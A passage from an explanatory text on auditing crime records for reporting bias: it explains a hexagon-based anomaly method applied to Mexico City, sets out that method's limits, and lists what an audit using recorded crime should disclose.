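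### Comparing an area with similar areas

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues look for unusual crime records but do not estimate how much crime is missing from them. They divide Mexico City into 1,058 hexagons and describe each one by how its recorded crimes are distributed across hours, days of the week and categories, and by measures such as the delay before people report. They then compare each hexagon with the 32 others whose patterns are most similar, score how far it differs from them, and flag the 53 hexagons with the highest scores. Of these, 45 stayed on the list at every comparison group size they tried, from 10 to 45 hexagons.

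A stable list can still consist of false alarms. The five hexagons with the highest scores had only 32 to 45 recorded crimes each over about nine years, close to the minimum of 30 for inclusion. When 33 crimes are spread over the 24 hours of the day and several categories, an odd pattern can easily arise by chance.

The method can also miss the differences in reporting that an audit by race needs to find. If residents of a neighbourhood report half as many crimes of every type at every hour, the shares stay the same and so does the score. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues also compare the number of crimes with the number in similar hexagons, but a low count may mean less crime rather than less reporting. And if reporting is low in all the mostly Black tracts of a city, each may look normal beside the others. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not detect differences that similar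 areas share. An auditor could use it to find places where the records need checking, but not to estimate a reporting ratio.

### What an audit should disclose

An audit that uses recorded crime should state:

- which offences the benchmark includes, and how many of the recorded crimes officers discovered themselves
- the reporting ratio it assumes, with the survey, years and offences behind it, and whether it compares people or places
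- the break-even reporting ratio, at which the conclusion would change
- the disparity ratio without any correction and at both ends of the plausible range
- whether the correction covers only residents' reporting or also officers' decisions about what to record
- any event during the audit period that could have changed reporting in some neighbourhoods more than in others
- for a rate estimated area by area, how many surveyed victims it rests on in each group of neighbourhoods
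- for a simulation or prediction model, the reporting rate it uses in each group, and how the results change when those rates do
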